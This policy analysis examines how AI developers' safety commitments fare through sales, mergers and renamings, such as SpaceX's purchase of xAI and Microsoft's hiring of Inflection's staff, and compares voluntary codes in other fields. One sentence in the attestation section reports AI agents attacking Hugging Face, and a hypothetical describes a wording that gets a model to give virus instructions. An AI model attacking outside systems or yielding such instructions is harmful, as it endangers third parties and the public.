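A commitment normally stays with the company that made it if that company still exists after a sale or change of name, but a new owner does not become a party to the commitment. If the company merges into another, the surviving company automatically takes over its legal obligations, which may not include a voluntary pledge. A buyer can also hire a laboratory's staff and license its technology without taking on its promises. xAI changed owner once and name twice in 2026, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in 2024.

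### Three kinds of deal

Suppose an outside company, Buyer, wants the example group's AI research, and Lab has published a safety framework in its own name.

If Buyer bought all of Lab's shares from Parent, Lab would still be the same company, with the same contracts, staff and framework, but Buyer could order it to weaken the framework. The sale would do more damage to the commitment if Parent had made it on behalf of the whole group, because Lab would leave the group on the day of the sale and Parent could no longer make Lab comply.

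Buyer could instead merge Lab into itself, so that Lab ceased to exist. Under American merger statutes, the surviving company takes over the other's property, contracts and debts. If Lab had a contract with App to monitor the chatbot for weapons research, Buyer would now owe App that monitoring. But Buyer may not inherit any obligation from Lab's framework, because a published policy usually isn't a contract. Buyer would clearly be making the promise only if it adopted the framework itself.

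A third option is for Buyer to hire Lab's researchers and pay for a licence to use the model. Buyer would then have the people and the technology without having promised anything, and Lab would keep its framework but have hardly anyone left to run the tests. American courts can hold a company that buys another's assets responsible for the seller's debts if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the deal was really a merger, if the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or if the parties meant to cheat creditors. These rules concern legal liabilities, so they wouldn't bind Buyer to Lab's voluntary framework.

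### A sale can create or remove a legal duty

A company's duties under a statute depend on what it does, regardless of what its predecessor promised. If Buyer places the model on the EU market under its own name, it has a provider's duties under the AI Act. It is unclear whether Lab's signature on the EU code would count as Buyer's, so Buyer would be wise to sign in its own name.

California's SB 53 could produce odder results, because the duty to have a framework depends partly on affiliates' revenue. If Parent sold Lab to a group with revenue of $100 million, Lab and its new affiliates would have combined revenue of $140 million, well below the $500 million threshold. Lab's framework would apparently change from compulsory to voluntary, even though its model and staff were the same. California could argue that Parent was still Lab's affiliate in the year whose revenue counts, since the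 law doesn't specify when two companies must be affiliates.

If Buyer only licensed Lab's finished model, it might have no duties under SB 53, because it would not have trained a frontier model itself.

### How SpaceX bought xAI

xAI had itself bought another company before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, dates xAI's purchase of X Holdings to 28 March 2025. This brought the social network X into the group. xAI had joined the Seoul commitments ten months earlier. If "xAI" in those commitments meant the whole group, the promise now extended to X as well, but if it meant a single company, X remained outside it.

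SpaceX then bought the enlarged group through two mergers under its *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026). The agreement is dated 31 January, and the purchase took effect on 2 February. In the first merger, a shell company created by SpaceX merged into X.AI Holdings Corp., the xAI group's holding company, which became a SpaceX subsidiary. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. ceased to exist when it merged into a second SpaceX shell, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

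The deal therefore ended X.AI Holdings Corp. but worked like a share purchase for X.AI LLC, which contracts with Grok's users. X.AI LLC was not a party to the agreement and was still the contracting company in xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 10 April.

The effect of the purchase on xAI's safety promises depends on which company "xAI" refers to. The name means X.AI Holdings Corp. in the merger agreement and X.AI LLC in the April terms, but xAI did not define it in the safety framework of December 2025. If the holding company made the promises in that framework, it ceased to exist about five weeks later. If X.AI LLC made them, the purchase left them in place.

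SpaceX had financial reasons to keep xAI's businesses in a subsidiary. Teslarati's *SpaceX’s xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm’s length*, relaying a Reuters report, describes a structure that kept xAI's legal exposure and debts, including at least $12 billion inherited from X, separate from SpaceX's. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, explained that when an acquired company becomes a subsidiary, its earlier liabilities don't necessarily become the parent's. The same reasoning applies to safety commitments, so SpaceX did not take on xAI's framework by buying the company.

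The D&O Diary (2026), a publication on directors' liability, argues that the deal made xAI's litigation and regulatory risks part of the SpaceX board's responsibilities. The two accounts are compatible. A person with a claim against xAI may be unable to sue SpaceX, but SpaceX's directors still have to monitor xAI because its losses would reduce SpaceX's value.

The purchase didn't change who had ultimate control, because Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI. SpaceX accounted for it as a deal between companies under common control, so SpaceX's revenue arguably counted towards xAI's revenue threshold under SB 53 even before the purchase.

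### Did xAI change its name or transfer its business?

The documents suggest that xAI changed its name rather than dissolved. In May 2026 Musk wrote on X that xAI would be dissolved as a separate company and become "SpaceXAI", according to Fakty's *Ілон Маск ліквідує xAI*, a Ukrainian news report. A legal dissolution would be more drastic than a sale, because a company that dissolves settles its debts, distributes what is left to its owners, and no longer exists to keep its promises.

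| Date | Document or event | Name used |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Consumer terms | xAI, L.L.C. |
| April 2026 | Consumer terms | X.AI LLC |
| 12 May 2026 | Business terms | X.AI LLC |
| 30 June 2026 | Safety framework | xAI LLC |
| July 2026 | First change of name | SpaceXAI |
| 4 October 2026 | Musk announces the second change | SpaceXSI |
| 27 October 2026 | Consumer and business terms | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC |

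The three older spellings presumably refer to one company. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) and the terms of April 2026 both describe it as a Nevada company. The US trademark office lists an application for the mark "SPACEXAI" dated 6 May (USPTO, 2026), but registering a brand doesn't rename a company. Six days later, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses still named X.AI LLC as the contracting company.

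Press reports differ on when the company was first renamed. Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* puts it in February, at the time of the purchase, and The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence* puts it in July. July fits the documents better, since the company still used its old name in contracts in April and May and in its framework at the end of June.

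Customers now contract with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, under SpaceXSI's consumer and business *Terms of Service* (both 2026). The company is probably X.AI LLC under a new name. Like X.AI LLC, it is a Nevada company, both press reports describe a renaming, and the defendant in the London lawsuit over Grok's images is SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, formerly xAI.

However, the October consumer terms don't mention X.AI LLC, so they don't rule out a transfer to a new company. The company can assign those terms "without restriction", so it could move its contracts to an affiliate without asking users. Nevada's company register should show whether there has been one company or two. Either way, Musk's statement hasn't come true legally, because customers still contract with a separate company rather than SpaceX itself.

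### Which of its commitments did xAI renew?

xAI has reissued one of its commitments since the purchase. xAI put a new version of its safety framework into effect on 30 June, five months after SpaceX took over and shortly before the first change of name. The new version did not add SpaceX as a party.

If xAI LLC has only changed its name, the June framework still binds it, because a new name doesn't release a company from its commitments. If it has transferred its business to a new company, that company would have to adopt the framework for it to apply. Reissuing the framework in the name of SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC would settle the question, but the company doesn't appear to have done this.

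In September 2026, seven months after the purchase and about two months after the first change of name, the European Commission still listed "xAI" as a signatory to the safety and security chapter of the EU code, with no sign that the signature had been renewed. The signature presumably stays with the company that gave it, so the old name doesn't mean it had lapsed. But a business customer whose contract is with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC could search the list for that name and wrongly conclude that its supplier had never signed.

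Neither xAI nor SpaceX seems to have restated the Seoul commitments since the purchase. On 29 September, Musk attended an event where technology leaders signed a new voluntary pledge. Jalopnik's *Why SpaceXAI Is Rebranding As SpaceXSI* (2026) describes the pledge as not legally binding and doesn't identify the companies it covers. Musk announced the second name change five days later, so if the pledge was made for "SpaceXAI", it uses an outdated name.

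In SpaceX's prospectus, "SpaceX" generally means Space Exploration Technologies Corp. and its consolidated subsidiaries, which include the AI business. This tells investors whose risks the prospectus describes. If a safety commitment used the same definition, it would at least be clear that SpaceX was making it on behalf of the AI company too.

### The letter to SpaceX's investors

The purchase gave critics of xAI's safety record a new audience in SpaceX's prospective investors. In May 2026, shortly before SpaceX published its prospectus, a group of non-profits sent these investors an open letter about "unpriced risks" from xAI. WIRED's *Former OpenAI Staffers Warn That xAI’s Poor Safety Record Could Complicate SpaceX’s* reports that Guidelight AI Standards, founded by the former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, co-wrote the letter. Encode AI, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates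 for Safe Science and Technology also signed it.

The letter asked SpaceX to disclose whether xAI would keep developing frontier models. SpaceX had recently agreed to sell much of its computing capacity to Anthropic, and according to the letter, this left xAI's future as a competitor unclear. If xAI did continue, the letter asked that xAI publish a safety and governance plan.

Hedley told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst among frontier developers "nearly across the board". That is a campaigner's judgement, but the letter also cited a *Washington Post* report that only "two or three" people at xAI were working on safety in January. If that is right, xAI's promises were at risk whoever owned it, because so few people were there to carry them out. The letter acknowledged some recent improvements, including a wider agreement to let the US government test models before release.

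SpaceX and xAI did not immediately respond to WIRED's request for comment. Two later documents addressed some of the same issues. The prospectus frankly disclosed legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026). In June, xAI published a new framework for "frontier AI models", which suggests that it meant to keep developing them. Neither document is good evidence that the letter had an effect, because securities law requires companies to disclose material risks and California requires large developers to publish a framework.

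### Inflection AI's promises and Microsoft's new staff

Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, joined the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and paid to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company and turned to selling AI to businesses.

Two months later, Inflection was among the 16 organisations that agreed to the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. By then it had lost most of the people who could have written one or carried it out. It doesn't seem to have published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, does not include Inflection in its list of developers with published policies.

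Five other Seoul signatories, including IBM and Mistral AI, are also missing from METR's list, so the loss of staff may not be the reason for Inflection's absence. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so Inflection could also argue that it had little to put in a framework if it no longer trained them.

Microsoft had also signed both pledges and is on METR's list, so its own promises could apply to the researchers' work after they moved there. That was luck, because if they had gone to a company that had signed nothing, the pledges would have stayed with Inflection while most of the expertise went elsewhere.

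Competition regulators have been more willing to consider the effect of such deals. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with its licence to Inflection's technology, counted as a merger under its rules, but cleared the deal. A safety code could similarly ask a company that acquires a laboratory's team and technology whether it will adopt the laboratory's commitments.

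### Does any code require notice of a new owner?

None of the AI codes and pledges discussed so far appears to require a signatory to announce a change of owner. The Seoul commitments let organisations change their approach if they publicly explain the change, but a company can change owners without changing its approach. The closest rules are in New York and Illinois, where a new owner should appear in a large developer's next ownership statement at the latest.

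xAI's lenders had negotiated better protection. The company's debt agreements contained a change-of-control clause, which could have forced it to repay bondholders immediately. But the clause made an exception for "permitted holders", meaning the principal investor and that investor's affiliates. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, thought that the exception would presumably cover SpaceX, because Musk controlled it, and that the way SpaceX had structured the deal removed any doubt. A safety code with a similar clause would probably have missed the purchase as well.

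The code would be better if it required signatories to give notice of any change in their legal name, immediate parent or ultimate parent. The signatory would have to state whether its commitments still stood, and a new parent would have to state whether it was adopting them. This rule would have covered SpaceX's purchase and both name changes. It would not have covered Inflection, which kept its name and wasn't bought, so the code would also need to require notice when a signatory licenses out its main model and loses most of its research staff.

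Thirty days would be a reasonable deadline. SpaceXSI had its new legal name in its customer terms 23 days after Musk announced the change, and it could have emailed the AI Office at the same time.

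## How do voluntary codes outside AI choose between parent and affiliate?

Voluntary codes in other fields cover affiliates in four main ways. A parent can sign for its whole group, a signer can list the affiliates its signature covers, each affiliate can sign for itself, or a signature can apply to a service. The EU's AI codes have no clear rule on this, so their drafters could adopt one of these approaches.

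Five codes show the range of approaches. American companies join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework to receive personal data from Europe. Members of the UN Global Compact commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a British charity, sets rules for companies' climate targets. Online platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers sign the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments recommend to companies.

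| Code | Who signs | Affiliates covered | Reporting | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Privacy Framework | An officer of a US company | US affiliates the company names | Public privacy notice, yearly re-certification | Action by a US regulator, removal from the list |
| UN Global Compact | The chief executive | All the signer's subsidiaries | Yearly public report | Removal from the list, mostly for not reporting |
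| SBTi | The company, with its board's approval | Normally the whole group | Public targets, assessment after about five years | The company must fix serious failures before it can validate new targets |
| Disinformation code | The organisation that provides the service | Depends on the services it signs for | Public reports, yearly independent audits | May count against a very large platform under EU law |
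| OECD Guidelines | Nobody | Every company in the group, according to its actual responsibilities | No yearly filing | Complaint to a government office that offers mediation |

### The parent signs for the whole group

A company joins the UN Global Compact when its chief executive signs a letter of commitment to the UN Secretary-General. The commitment covers every subsidiary, branch and country office, according to the Compact's *Business application handbook*. A subsidiary in this sense is a company whose financial and operating decisions the parent can dominate, so a joint venture with two equal owners might fall outside both owners' commitments.

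The UN Global Compact assumes that all of a group's subsidiaries take part if the chief executive at the top of the group embraces its ten principles. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this reasoning the "leadership principle".

In the example group, Parent's signature would cover Lab, App and Europe, but the hospital in Lyon might find only Parent's name on the public list. Subsidiaries get their own entries if they join separately or Parent encourages them to join under its umbrella. Otherwise, they can only refer to their parent's commitment, according to the UN Global Compact Network Germany's *Overview of participation options for subsidiaries in the UN Global Compact*.

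The assumption behind the leadership principle may be wrong. In *United Nations corporate partnerships*, UN inspectors Fall and Zahran (2010) concluded that the chief executive's letter didn't sufficiently guarantee that a company would involve its subsidiaries. They also thought the yearly reports were a poor way to check whether companies applied the principles. Global Compact officials replied that admission was never a certificate of good behaviour and that the initiative existed to help companies learn.

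That is still the organisation's position, and its penalties reflect it. The Global Compact publicly labels a company "non-communicating" if it misses its yearly report, and removes it if it goes another year without reporting. For serious abuse of the principles, it removes a company only as a last resort, and only if the company admits the abuse or a court finds it guilty. Parent would therefore be more likely to be removed for not filing a report than for filing one that glossed over App's failures.

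The Global Compact also has a rule to stop a group from using one respectable subsidiary to improve its image. It doesn't admit tobacco manufacturers. A subsidiary that doesn't make tobacco itself can apply, unless its group earns more than 5% of its revenue from making tobacco products. An AI code could similarly refuse Europe's signature if Lab, which creates most of the risk, has declined to sign.

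### PetroChina and its parent

Under the Global Compact's rule, a parent's signature covers its subsidiaries, but a subsidiary's signature doesn't cover its parent. This mattered in a dispute over PetroChina, the publicly traded arm of China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), because PetroChina had joined in 2007 without its parent.

In December 2008 two campaign groups, Investors Against Genocide and SOMO, filed a formal complaint that PetroChina was complicit in human rights abuses in Darfur, Sudan. They wanted the UN Global Compact to remove the company if its complaints procedure produced no satisfactory result within three months. More than 80 organisations supported them, according to Global Compact Critics' *NGOs to Further Challenge UN Global Compact to Uphold Its "Integrity Measures"* (2009), a campaigners' account.

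The UN Global Compact's office declined to treat the complaint as being about one company. It argued that the same concerns could apply to many companies in conflict-prone countries, and that critics had singled out PetroChina largely because it had joined the Compact. It also mentioned that CNPC was "not yet a participant", although CNPC had helped set up the Compact's local network in Sudan.

*The Janus Head* (van Til, 2009) reports that the two sides then corresponded about whether PetroChina and CNPC were really separate companies. The answer affected both what PetroChina had to answer for and whose good works it could cite.

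The Global Compact's board kept PetroChina as a participant. 3BL Media's *PetroChina allowed to remain in Compact club* reports that the board cited CNPC's support for sustainable development in Sudan and its work with the local network. The board's vice-chair, Mark Moody-Stuart, made the same point, according to Global Compact Critics' *Global Compact Board rejects complaint and commends CNPC* (2009).

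The board therefore gave the subsidiary credit for its parent's conduct, even though the parent had still not signed when the complaint arrived. This seems unfair to the complainants. If CNPC's good works counted in PetroChina's favour, any harm CNPC did in Sudan should have counted against PetroChina. If CNPC had signed, the commitment would have covered both companies, which would have removed the argument about whether they were separate. The result might still have been the same, since the office objected to pursuing any single company.

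An AI code with the same rule would have the same weakness. If Google LLC signed, its signature would cover its subsidiaries but not its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's good record should then count as evidence that Google LLC had kept its promise only if a bad record could count as evidence that it hadn't.

### The signer lists the companies it covers

The Data Privacy Framework has the opposite default, excluding an affiliate unless the signer includes it. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries, and the framework lets European organisations send data to American companies that have certified their compliance with its privacy principles. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework Principles* make joining voluntary but require companies that join to comply fully.

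A corporate officer certifies compliance for the company and for every American affiliate the company wants to cover. The company must also name these affiliates in its privacy notice, so people can see which companies have promised to protect their data.

European companies can't join, even as affiliates, because American regulators enforce the framework. A company must be under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation, as the EDPB (2026), the board of EU privacy regulators, explains. In the example group, Parent could list Lab and App if they are American, but not Europe. The restriction makes sense for data leaving the EU, since European law already applies to Europe, but an AI code would have no reason to copy it.

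Before European organisations send data to an American subsidiary whose parent has joined, they must check the list to see whether the parent's certification includes that subsidiary, according to earlier guidance from the EDPB (2024). The hospital would have to make the same check with an AI code, but it would know where to look.

BBB National Programs, an American organisation that runs a complaints service for companies in the framework, also sets conditions for listing an affiliate. The affiliate must follow the same privacy policy as the main company and share one contact point for complaints with it. Each covered subsidiary must post the policy on its website. An affiliate that wants a different policy has to apply separately. Under a similar AI rule, App would publish the group's safety framework on its own website, where the hospital could read it and find the name of someone to complain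 to.

The Department of Commerce keeps a public list of participants, removes companies that don't re-certify each year, and keeps a public record of those it has removed. The European Commission could usefully keep such a record for its general-purpose AI code, since eight names have disappeared from the code's list without explanation.

A company that leaves the Data Privacy Framework must keep applying the principles to the data it received as a member and confirm this every year, protect that data in another approved way, or return or delete it. If the Department removes a company for persistent failure to comply, the company must return or delete the data. A withdrawal rule for AI could similarly let App leave a code but require it to keep its safeguards on any model it had obtained as a member.

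The main weakness of a list is that the signer decides which companies are on it. Parent could include Lab, which has a careful testing team, and leave out App, which has removed a filter. A list can also go out of date when the group buys or creates a company. Both problems would be smaller if the signer also had to list the affiliates it had left out and explain why.

### A group target or a subsidiary's own target

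Under the SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria* (2026), which take effect in February 2027, a company normally sets its targets at the level of the ultimate parent and includes the activities of all subsidiaries. A subsidiary can set its own target if it operates as a distinct business and can justify the choice. It must then include any companies below it and give the SBTi the full legal name of its ultimate parent.

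The SBTi prefers that the parent set the target because a group target is more consistent and simplifies reporting. *Science-based targets 101* (2026), the SBTi's guidance on the rules now in force, lists a parent that isn't ready and a subsidiary that wants to move faster or further than the rest of the group as reasons for the subsidiary to go first.

App could probably justify its own target, because it sells a product to its own customers. Lab might find it harder to justify one if it works mainly for the rest of the group. App and Lab couldn't submit a joint target, because the SBTi doesn't accept one target from several sister companies unless they are legally consolidated under one parent. They would need separate targets or one from Parent.

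The SBTi requires a parent that submits a target to upload a file listing every company inside the boundary and the parent's ownership stake in each. Combining this list with a signature for the whole group is better than using either alone, because Parent can't quietly leave App out and an assessor can see which companies Parent thinks it controls.

The SBTi bases the strictness of its requirements on the size of the whole group, even if only a subsidiary sets a target. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) explains that this keeps the rules fair between large groups, whichever level of the group sets the target. The revenue threshold for the large-company category is €450 million. Lab's own $40 million is below that, but Parent's $3 billion would put Lab in the category, and Lab would then need independent assurance of its starting emissions. California's SB 53 uses affiliates'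 revenue in much the same way.

The SBTi also limits what affiliates can say about each other's targets. A subsidiary may mention its parent's target but shouldn't suggest that the target is its own. A parent may mention a subsidiary's target but shouldn't imply that it applies to the whole group. AI codes could adopt this rule almost word for word. App could then tell customers that Parent had adopted a safety framework, but not that App had.

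The board of the company setting the targets, or its equivalent, must approve them and accept overall accountability. The SBTi also considered requiring a public commitment before validation but dropped the idea, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*. If Lab set its own target, Lab's board would approve it, and Parent's board would have no formal role.

Groups also need a common way to decide which companies they control. In a public consultation, 49% of respondents wanted a choice between the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, and the boundary in their financial statements. The SBTi concluded that allowing this choice could make results inconsistent, and about 90% of companies in its pilot preferred the Protocol (SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026)). The final rules require the Protocol's approach or one that a regulator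 mandates. The choice would be easier for an AI code, because laws such as SB 53 already define an affiliate.

Large companies must hire an independent assurer to check their emissions data, as neither the SBTi nor the bodies that validate targets do this. A validation body assesses these companies' progress at the end of each cycle, normally five years. A company that misses a target must disclose why and how it will respond. It can't have new targets validated until it has resolved any serious failures to meet the rules.

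The SBTi handles changes of ownership better than the AI codes do. After a merger, purchase or sale, a company must consider whether its starting emissions are still accurate. If any of the three standard categories of emissions has changed by 5% or more, the company must recalculate its starting emissions and send the new figures for review.

### The signature attaches to a service

The European Commission explains that each signatory to the disinformation code fills in a document choosing the commitments relevant to its services. This is probably because the signatories are so varied. The European Audiovisual Observatory lists large and small online services, public authorities and civil society groups among those who can sign, and a fact-checking charity, for example, could hardly commit to changing how a social network ranks posts.

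If App signed a similar code for its chatbot, the promise would apply to the product the hospital uses, so the hospital would not have to work out how Parent, Lab and Europe were related. But App's signature would not cover a second product that Lab sold directly, or a stronger model that Lab used only for research. Europe would be involved only because it supplies the chatbot to customers.

It can also be hard to tell where a service ends. X left Grok out of its risk reports, so if it had signed such a code for its social network, it might have argued that Grok was a separate service. The code should require signatories to name the AI features built into each service, including those an affiliate provides.

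In July 2025, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation became part of the system for enforcing the EU's Digital Services Act, at the signatories' request. Independent auditors now check every year whether signatories keep their commitments, according to the European Commission. The code is also a benchmark for judging whether very large platforms have done enough to reduce the risks they create. It had hardly changed since 2022, so companies became subject to audits on largely the same commitments they had made voluntarily.

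The same could happen with an AI code. If a corporate group casually signs one under a brand name, an auditor could later ask which company made each promise.

### Guidelines that nobody signs

Governments address the OECD Guidelines to every entity in a multinational group, including the parent and local companies. Companies don't sign the Guidelines, so the question of which entity should sign doesn't arise. Governments expect the entities to help one another follow the Guidelines, according to how the group divides responsibility in practice. The reasoning is that some subsidiaries run themselves and others only carry out instructions, so a single rule about parents would often be wrong.

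For the example group, this would mean that Lab answers for testing the model and App for the chatbot's filters and system prompt. Europe would answer for what it tells customers. Parent would answer for any release it had ordered, even though it had not trained any model or signed anything. None of the four could avoid responsibility by pointing to another company's signature.

However, outsiders may not learn how a group divides responsibility until something goes wrong. They can then complain to a national contact point, an office that each participating government must set up. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine a company. The approach works well for dividing blame after an accident, but it gives the hospital little to check before buying the chatbot.

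### What each method reaches in the example group

| Method | Lab | App | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent signs for all | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Parent lists affiliates | Covered if listed | Covered if listed | Covered if listed, but not eligible under the Data Privacy Framework |
| Each affiliate signs | Covered if Lab signs | Covered if App signs | Covered if Europe signs |
| App signs for the chatbot | Not covered for its other products or internal models | Covered for the chatbot | Not bound, though customers get a chatbot that App has promised to keep safe |

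Having Parent sign looks best in the table, but the promise would still be Parent's, so a customer might have to take a complaint about App to Parent.

The methods also differ in whether and when they cover a newly acquired company. Suppose Parent buys a fifth company, Tutor, which puts Lab's model into a homework app for children. Parent's signature would cover Tutor from the first day, perhaps before anyone at Tutor had read the code. A list would cover Tutor only once Parent updated it. If Tutor had to sign for itself, coverage could take longer still. App's signature for the chatbot would never cover the homework app.

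If Parent instead sold App, only App's own signature would still cover it. A group that expects to buy and sell companies therefore has a reason to have both the parent and its subsidiaries sign in their own names, which the Global Compact already allows.

### A shared model doesn't add up like emissions

The comparison with climate targets is weakest where several companies use the same AI model, because emissions can be counted company by company and added up. In an example from the SBTi's guidance, a parent and the six companies below it together emit 100 tonnes of greenhouse gases. The parent must include at least 95% of the total, so it can leave out a subsidiary that emits 2 tonnes, and the size of the omission is known.

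The risks from an AI model can't be divided like this. Suppose that a certain wording gets Lab's model to explain how to make a dangerous virus. App's chatbot, Tutor's homework app and Europe's customer service assistant all run on the model, so they all have the flaw. Europe's assistant may handle only 2% of the group's conversations, but leaving it out of the framework could leave out far more than 2% of the risk. If App and Tutor have good filters and Europe has none, a person who wants the instructions will use Europe's assistant, and may need only one complete answer.

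An AI code therefore shouldn't copy the SBTi's 5% allowance, at least for products that use a frontier model. It also has more reason than an emissions code to insist that the laboratory is covered. Cutting one factory's emissions doesn't reduce those of the factory next door, but if Lab retrains the model to refuse the dangerous request, the fix can reach every product in the group, provided each company installs the new version.

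Emissions can also overlap between companies, because a company's accounts can include emissions that its suppliers and customers report too. The SBTi's new rules let business partners share responsibility for some of these overlapping emissions. Counting the same tonne twice adds no gas to the atmosphere, but giving the same flawed model to another company creates a new way for someone to misuse it.

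Under one method in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company that owns half of a joint venture counts half of the venture's emissions. A safety framework for a chatbot can't be divided by ownership share, so an AI code would have to make one or both owners responsible for the whole product.

The speed of change also matters. A yearly report or a five-year target may suit a power plant, which changes slowly, but App can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, and a report from the previous spring would not cover the new prompt.

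Personal data is a better comparison than emissions because companies can copy it and pass it on, as they can with AI models. When a company in the Data Privacy Framework gives data to a third party that will decide how to use it, the recipient must agree by contract to provide the same level of protection and to warn the company if it no longer can. If the third party only acts on the company's behalf, the company stays liable for how the third party handles the data, unless the company proves that it wasn't responsible for the damage. The Department of Commerce can also ask the company for a summary or copy of the privacy terms in its contract with a third party acting on its behalf.

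Lab's licence to App could include similar terms, requiring App to warn Lab before removing a safeguard and letting a regulator ask to see the contract. These terms would protect people even if App had signed no code, and would work equally well for customers outside the group. They would not undo a failure, though. A company can delete personal data it should not have, but even if App deleted its copy of the model, neither Lab nor App could take back instructions the chatbot had already given someone.

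## Who inside a group can vouch that the framework is followed, and who checks?

No one person in a corporate group is likely to know enough to vouch for a whole safety framework, because the people with authority over every company in the group rarely see the daily testing. Listed companies have the same problem with their accounts, and many solve it by having each unit's managers sign before senior executives do. AI codes and laws have begun to add board committees and outside auditors, often without specifying which company's board or records are involved.

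### Authority without knowledge

Suppose Parent's chief executive wants to attest that the whole group followed its framework last quarter. Lab ran 40 safety tests on a new model. Its head of safety condensed the results to ten pages for Lab's managers, who sent Parent a paragraph reporting no serious concerns. Each summary may have been fair, but the chief executive can't tell from the paragraph whether Lab skipped a test or explained away a bad result.

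The head of safety could attest to the tests from direct knowledge, but doesn't know whether App kept its filter on and can't order App to answer. The head of safety would also normally lack the authority to sign the EU code.

Staff concerns can also fail to change what a company does. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. An attestation signed only by a chief executive can omit such concerns. Requiring the staff closest to the work to sign as well would give them a chance to put their concerns on record.

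### How managers certify accounts from the bottom up

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act makes the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They must also set up, and accept responsibility for, controls that bring them information about the company and its consolidated subsidiaries.

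The Act doesn't prescribe how. Many companies use sub-certification, in which managers below the top officers certify first. Each quarter, the head and finance manager of each unit confirm that its figures are right and its controls worked, and list any exceptions. Divisional managers review these certificates and sign for their own level. A committee at head office then decides whether any exception needs correcting or disclosing, and the two top officers sign last. They can't have anyone else sign for them, and they remain responsible for what they certify even though others have signed below them.

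A manager who has to sign personally has a reason to check first, and an investigator can later see who knew what. Signing is much less useful if managers sign whatever head office sends them. Because even a careful signer is reporting on their own work, the Act also requires management to assess financial controls every year and, at larger listed companies, requires the outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls.

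### A safety certificate for the example group

The same method could work for a safety framework if each person certified only what their company controls.

| Who signs | What they certify | What they can't vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's head of safety | Lab ran all 40 tests on the version it released and reported every failure | What App connected to the model |
| App's head of product | App kept Lab's filter on and told Lab about new tools | Whether Lab's tests were good enough |
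| Europe's managing director | Europe sent every serious customer complaint to Lab and App within two days | Whether they acted on it |
| Parent's chief executive | Parent overruled no safety decision, and someone checked the other three certificates against each other | Anything the other three failed to notice |

Checking the certificates against each other matters because they can all be true while the product is unsafe. Suppose Lab certifies that it tested version 3.0, and App certifies that its filter was on. Both statements are true, but App has fine-tuned its copy of the model and nobody has tested the result. Parent can catch this gap only if both companies identify the exact model version, system prompt and tools that their certificates cover.

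Accountants can already check one group company's records against another's. If Lab records $10 million in licence fees from App, App should record $10 million in costs, and a mismatch shows that something is wrong. A safety framework has no matching entries unless the group creates them, for example by requiring Lab to list every model version it supplies and App to list every version it receives.

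Quarterly certificates would also be too slow on their own. App could sign on 31 March and change its system prompt on 1 April. Lab and App should therefore also certify before each release or major change, and use the quarterly certificate to confirm that they did.

### When one affiliate refuses to sign

Suppose App's head of product refuses to sign because the filter was off for nine days in May and App kept no record of the chatbot's answers. The refusal is useful because Parent learns of a failure that might never have appeared in a summary.

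Parent could delay its own attestation while someone from outside App investigates. It could also attest for Lab and Europe only, and state publicly that App isn't covered and why. Replacing App's head of product with someone more willing to sign would remove the warning without fixing anything. Signing for the whole group anyway would be worse, because the chief executive would know that App didn't support the statement.

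Parent can honestly exclude App from its attestation, but the attestation is then little help to the hospital in Lyon, which uses App's chatbot. Parent should name the excluded company and product at the top of the attestation. If it named them only in a footnote, most customers would think the chatbot was covered.

A listed company has less freedom with its accounts, because it can't drop a subsidiary's results when a manager refuses to certify them. American regulators do let management leave a newly bought business out of the yearly assessment of controls for up to a year, provided the company discloses this. A safety attestation could give Tutor, the homework-app company from the earlier example, a similar period to adjust, but a year would be far too long for a product that children are already using.

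A refusal by Lab would be more serious than one by App because every product in the group runs on Lab's model. If Lab refused, App and Europe could certify only that they had taken proper care with a model its maker wouldn't vouch for.

The main weakness of using signed attestations inside a group is that the parent company can dismiss anyone who refuses to sign. Any refusal should therefore go to independent directors and management at the same time.

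### Four jobs under Commitment 8 of the EU code

The EU code for general-purpose AI deals with internal responsibility in Commitment 8 of its Safety and Security chapter. A signatory must define who manages systemic risk at every level of its organisation, and must cover four jobs:

- **Oversight.** A board committee or another suitable independent body supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates, and give parts of the job to managers below them.
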